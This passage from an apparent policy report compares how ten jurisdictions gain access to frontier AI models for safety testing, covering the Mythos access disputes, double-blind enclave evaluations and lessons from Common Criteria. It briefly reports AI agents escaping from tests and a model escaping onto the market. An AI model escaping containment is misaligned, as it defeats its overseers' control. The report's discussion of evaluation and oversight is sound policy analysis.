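Embedded evaluators therefore have to work mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area, or in London when evaluating Google DeepMind. A country without a frontier developer can train and pay them, but they will have to work abroad.

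### Ten jurisdictions compared

The ratings are the author's judgement as of early December 2026. They are least certain for the five smaller institutes, in Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and India.

| Jurisdiction | Unreleased models | Legal power to demand them | Specialists | Money | Secure facilities | Credibility abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Strong | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
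| Washington | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| United Kingdom | Partial | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| European Union | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Japan | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Singapore | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Canada | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
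| South Korea | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| India | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| China | Its own developers only | Strong at home | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |

California's advantage is that OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and many possible recruits are close together. However, donors supply most of the money, and the state's proposals for compulsory checks aren't law yet. The federal government can also restrict work there. In June 2026 it restricted exports of two Anthropic models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, says such controls covered all foreign nationals, including those working for American AI companies. Under such a rule, an evaluation team in San Francisco could suddenly lose its British or Indian members.

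The United States has classified facilities and agencies with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. Its testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), cannot require developers to submit models, and its credibility is falling. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Supporters think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but those ties could also lead other governments to doubt that its favourable reports are complete.

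Britain scores well on every criterion except legal power and secure access. UK AISI has the largest public budget, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the government is considering a law on reporting serious incidents. Such a law wouldn't by itself let the institute require developers to hand over a model.

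The EU can fine a company that refuses it access to a model, though probably only once the model is on the European market. Its safety unit is less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff, and it buys some of its expertise from American non-profits.

Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and India all set up AI safety institutes in 2024 or 2025. None is home to a developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, which weakens their access but also gives them less reason to protect one. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and places safety duties on the largest models, although the government has postponed fines for at least a year. Japan's 2025 law relies on cooperation and has no penalties. Canada's main AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Singapore and India mostly rely on voluntary arrangements, and India's institute works through a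 network of universities and has little money of its own for testing.

China has leading developers, experienced researchers and a government that can require security assessments before a chatbot reaches the public. Those assessments deal largely with political and other content. American developers wouldn't send unreleased models to China, and Western governments would probably distrust a favourable Chinese verdict on a Chinese model. Those governments can partly check such models themselves, because many Chinese developers publish their weights. The AI Office also sent its August information requests to Chinese companies, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

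### Who got Claude Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. UK AISI was among the first to test it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that Mythos became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, in three of ten attempts.

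Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, had discussed Claude Mythos with Anthropic but couldn't test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. US agencies weren't guaranteed access either. Transformer noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos in April, while CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, reportedly lacked it.

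The European Commission spent weeks unsuccessfully seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the AI Office. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reports that American officials had also blocked wider distribution of Mythos on security grounds, and that the Commission was sending staff to San Francisco to make its case.

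Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model in late May. Months of negotiation followed over what the agency could do with the model, and the June export restrictions complicated the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

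UK AISI didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its release either. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not be able to test OpenAI's or Anthropic's next models.

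| Model | Released | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, to selected organisations | Tested in April | No access reported |
| Mythos 5 | June | – | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected organisations | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release | Access about a week after release |

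The American government was at least partly the cause. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, and had now reversed that decision. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. UK AISI has since published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it still has access to at least some of the strongest models.

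Miles Brundage called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent", partly because UK AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought a British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious", since the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset. October's reversal counts somewhat against his view, but it also supports his main point, because Britain lost its early access after a US government request and regained it when that government changed its mind. Britain could do little about either decision.

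### Voluntary access and legal powers

Voluntary access has served Britain well because the AI Security Institute is useful to developers. They get free tests from people with experience in intelligence and security, and the institute says its close relationships with them give it a privileged view of how they build their models. A regulator that could fine developers would probably learn less about this informally. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues instead that an institute that relies on voluntary access "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory.

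The Mythos case doesn't show that compulsory testing works better. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission said in May it would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. ENISA got the model 39 days after those powers took effect (author's arithmetic), but the Commission wouldn't say whether the pressure had made a difference. Access came through negotiation, and it went to a cybersecurity agency rather than to the office that enforces the AI Act. The view in Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that the handover was an early use of the Act therefore seems doubtful.

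The AI Office has used its new powers cautiously. It sent its first information requests in late August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

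Limits on when the Commission can evaluate models are a bigger weakness than caution. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that it will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, unless the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even that exception may go too far for some experts, who, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

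In the official's view, UK AISI can see a model before release but might lose access at any time, while the AI Office has a firmer right of access that starts later. The EU's power is still valuable because a 3% fine on a developer with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion (author's arithmetic), far more than the developer would spend on cooperating. But if the US government forbade an export that the EU demanded, the developer would have to break US or EU rules or leave the European market.

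### Testing a model from another country

In most remote tests, the developer can read the evaluator's questions, which may then leak into a later model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

An evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers hardly ever hand over their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received frontier weights for the purpose of keeping a test secret. Their method puts the model and the questions together on a third machine, inside a secure enclave that neither side can look into:

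1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the machine off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. Each side uploads its files in encrypted form. It can hide parts of its code, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
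5. Each side reviews the code it can see. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them. It then shuts down and destroys its encryption keys.

The guarantee depends on secret numbers that the chip's manufacturer builds into each processor. They let the processor prove that it is genuine and encrypt everything in its memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents. Users still have to trust that this company and the manufacturer are not colluding against them.

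In the summer of 2026, AVERI used the method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind, on safety questions that no model had seen before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in the local context. This work went beyond the 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI, which used the obsolete model GPT-2 and five sample questions. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

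The pilot fell short of the design in ways that matter most when the two sides distrust each other. Google couldn't rebuild the model's software entirely from public components in the time available, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the operating system to check it. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computer and ran the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would want someone else to at least supply the computer and run the verification service.

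The test also used only one processor, while the largest models need many working together, and nobody has yet shown the method on an encrypted cluster. The encryption is supposed to slow the processor by less than 5%, and at $3 an hour each, eight processors would cost about $4,000 for a week (author's arithmetic), so computing isn't the main expense. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review take up most of the effort, which should fall if the parties can reuse them.

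Some evaluation work can't be done in an enclave, such as interviewing staff or following a decision through a company's messages. A cyber test that needs a large simulated network would have to fit that network inside the enclave or connect the two safely. The results apply to the copy of the model that the developer uploaded, which may lack the filters and monitoring used with the version on sale.

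Double-blind testing makes distance less important, but governments can still restrict access across borders. An enclave in Virginia could let an evaluator in Singapore test a model whose weights never leave the United States. That might reassure American officials, but they could still forbid it. In June they cut off foreign users who had never held the weights either. For a country like Singapore or Japan, double-blind tests are a good way to run local or secret questions on a model, but only if its developer is willing.

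### Three ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every country builds its own institute | No country depends on another's findings | Too few specialists, and too many requests to each developer |
| A few hosts serve many countries | Lowest cost, and best use of existing access | Clients lose out if the host loses access or hides results |
| Countries specialise and accept each other's results | Less duplication, with the work still spread out | Needs shared methods and a lot of trust |

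If each of the nine governments compared here (counting the United States once) built a centre like IFP's $84 million-a-year design, together they would spend $756 million a year and employ 1,656 people (author's arithmetic), several times the field's workforce at the start of 2026. Nine institutes would also be asking developers for access to the same model in the few weeks before release. Most developers would probably give early access to two or three and tell the rest to wait.

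Duplicating tests is especially wasteful when they soon stop being useful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The two Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. Having eight other countries build the same test would have made little sense.

Sharing one host is much cheaper. If thirty countries split UK AISI's £66 million budget equally, each would pay £2.2 million ($2.9 million), enough to employ about eight evaluators of its own (author's arithmetic). But a failure at the host would affect them all, as when UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1. If CAISSI were their host, they would now lack its reports, which it no longer publishes. Client countries could reduce this risk by placing staff in the host's teams and insisting on a written right to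 the full results.

Britain has taken small steps towards hosting this capacity. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in November, commits the two governments only to explore sharing testing practices and knowledge of what advanced models can do. It doesn't mention sharing unpublished test results.

Specialisation would let Britain concentrate on cyberattacks, for example, while Singapore tested models in Asian languages and the United States handled nuclear secrets. If each of the nine governments wrote the hypothetical 30-task suite described earlier, they would spend $8.1 million in total. If one wrote it and two others repeated its test, writing would cost $900,000 and the repeats $414,000 per model (author's arithmetic). Without the repeats, the other governments would be relying on a single institute's results, including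 any mistakes in them.

### What happened with Common Criteria

Governments have tried mutual recognition for computer security through Common Criteria, an international standard for testing products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to check its product against a written list of security claims. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other participating countries accept without repeating the tests.

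Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States signed the first agreement in 1998. About 30 countries now take part, including Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India. Somewhat more than half issue certificates, and the others only accept them. China has never joined. Laboratories have tested several thousand products under the system. A company that sells smart cards in many countries saves a great deal by certifying them only once.

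Common Criteria security certificates were often narrower than buyers assumed. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received one in October 2002 at the fourth of seven levels, then the highest that members automatically accepted from each other. Its requirements assumed a well-managed network without determined attackers. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread through computers running Windows 2000 and its successor. The certificate was technically correct, but it covered little of the danger that most users faced. A jurisdiction that accepted a foreign AI evaluation without reading its conditions could also assume that it covered more than it did.

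Deeper tests also missed flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found one in Infineon's security chips that had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Mutual recognition gave each country a reason not to re-examine the chips, although it didn't cause the flaw.

Trust between the members had already weakened by then. In 2014 they limited automatic recognition to the two lowest levels, except for products tested against detailed requirements the members had written together. Several European countries still accept each other's higher-level certificates under a separate agreement. The United States wants products for its national security systems to meet requirements it has approved. Britain, one of the founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts those issued by other members.

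For frontier AI, this suggests starting with shallow tests that others can repeat. Governments might accept each other's AAL-1 results fairly soon. Unless they already share intelligence, they seem much less likely to accept a foreign AAL-3 audit, which depends on confidential evidence and the auditors' judgement. Written requirements would have to specify the exact version of the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the budget for each. Results would also have to expire much sooner than Common Criteria certificates, which normally last five years.

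### Joint tests and the joint statement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network changed its name in late 2025 to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, and Britain now coordinates it.

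Members have run the same tests to see whether they get the same results. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the scores. The second covered ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and AI graders didn't always agree with human ones. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

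These exercises lay the groundwork for mutual recognition, but much of it is still missing. The first two used models whose weights anyone could download, so the members didn't have to work out how to get access. The American and British institutes jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, but their arrangement with the companies didn't include the other members.

Political support for shared testing grew quickly after the summer's incidents. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for compulsory tests before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The statement says governments should coordinate common standards and make sure that countries in every region can get "trusted evaluation",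 and it asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

Leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries signed the statement at its launch, along with the president of the European Commission. Support later reached nearly 30 countries, according to the Finnish foreign ministry (reported by Jefferson Public Radio). The statement creates no binding rules or new agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* also lists India, South Korea and Japan as absent. Of the nine governments compared here, only the EU, Canada and Singapore had signed.

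The signatories want access, but most have no leading developer to demand it from. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, suggests that mid-sized countries could combine their economic weight with California's to persuade the largest companies. This is sensible because California is home to the developers, which have customers in those countries. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a digital rights advocate, doubts that an international system will get far until the United States has a national one. The Mythos episode supports his view, since California had no say when the federal government restricted the models.

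*Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to go further with an international pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that the pact would need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form it would take.
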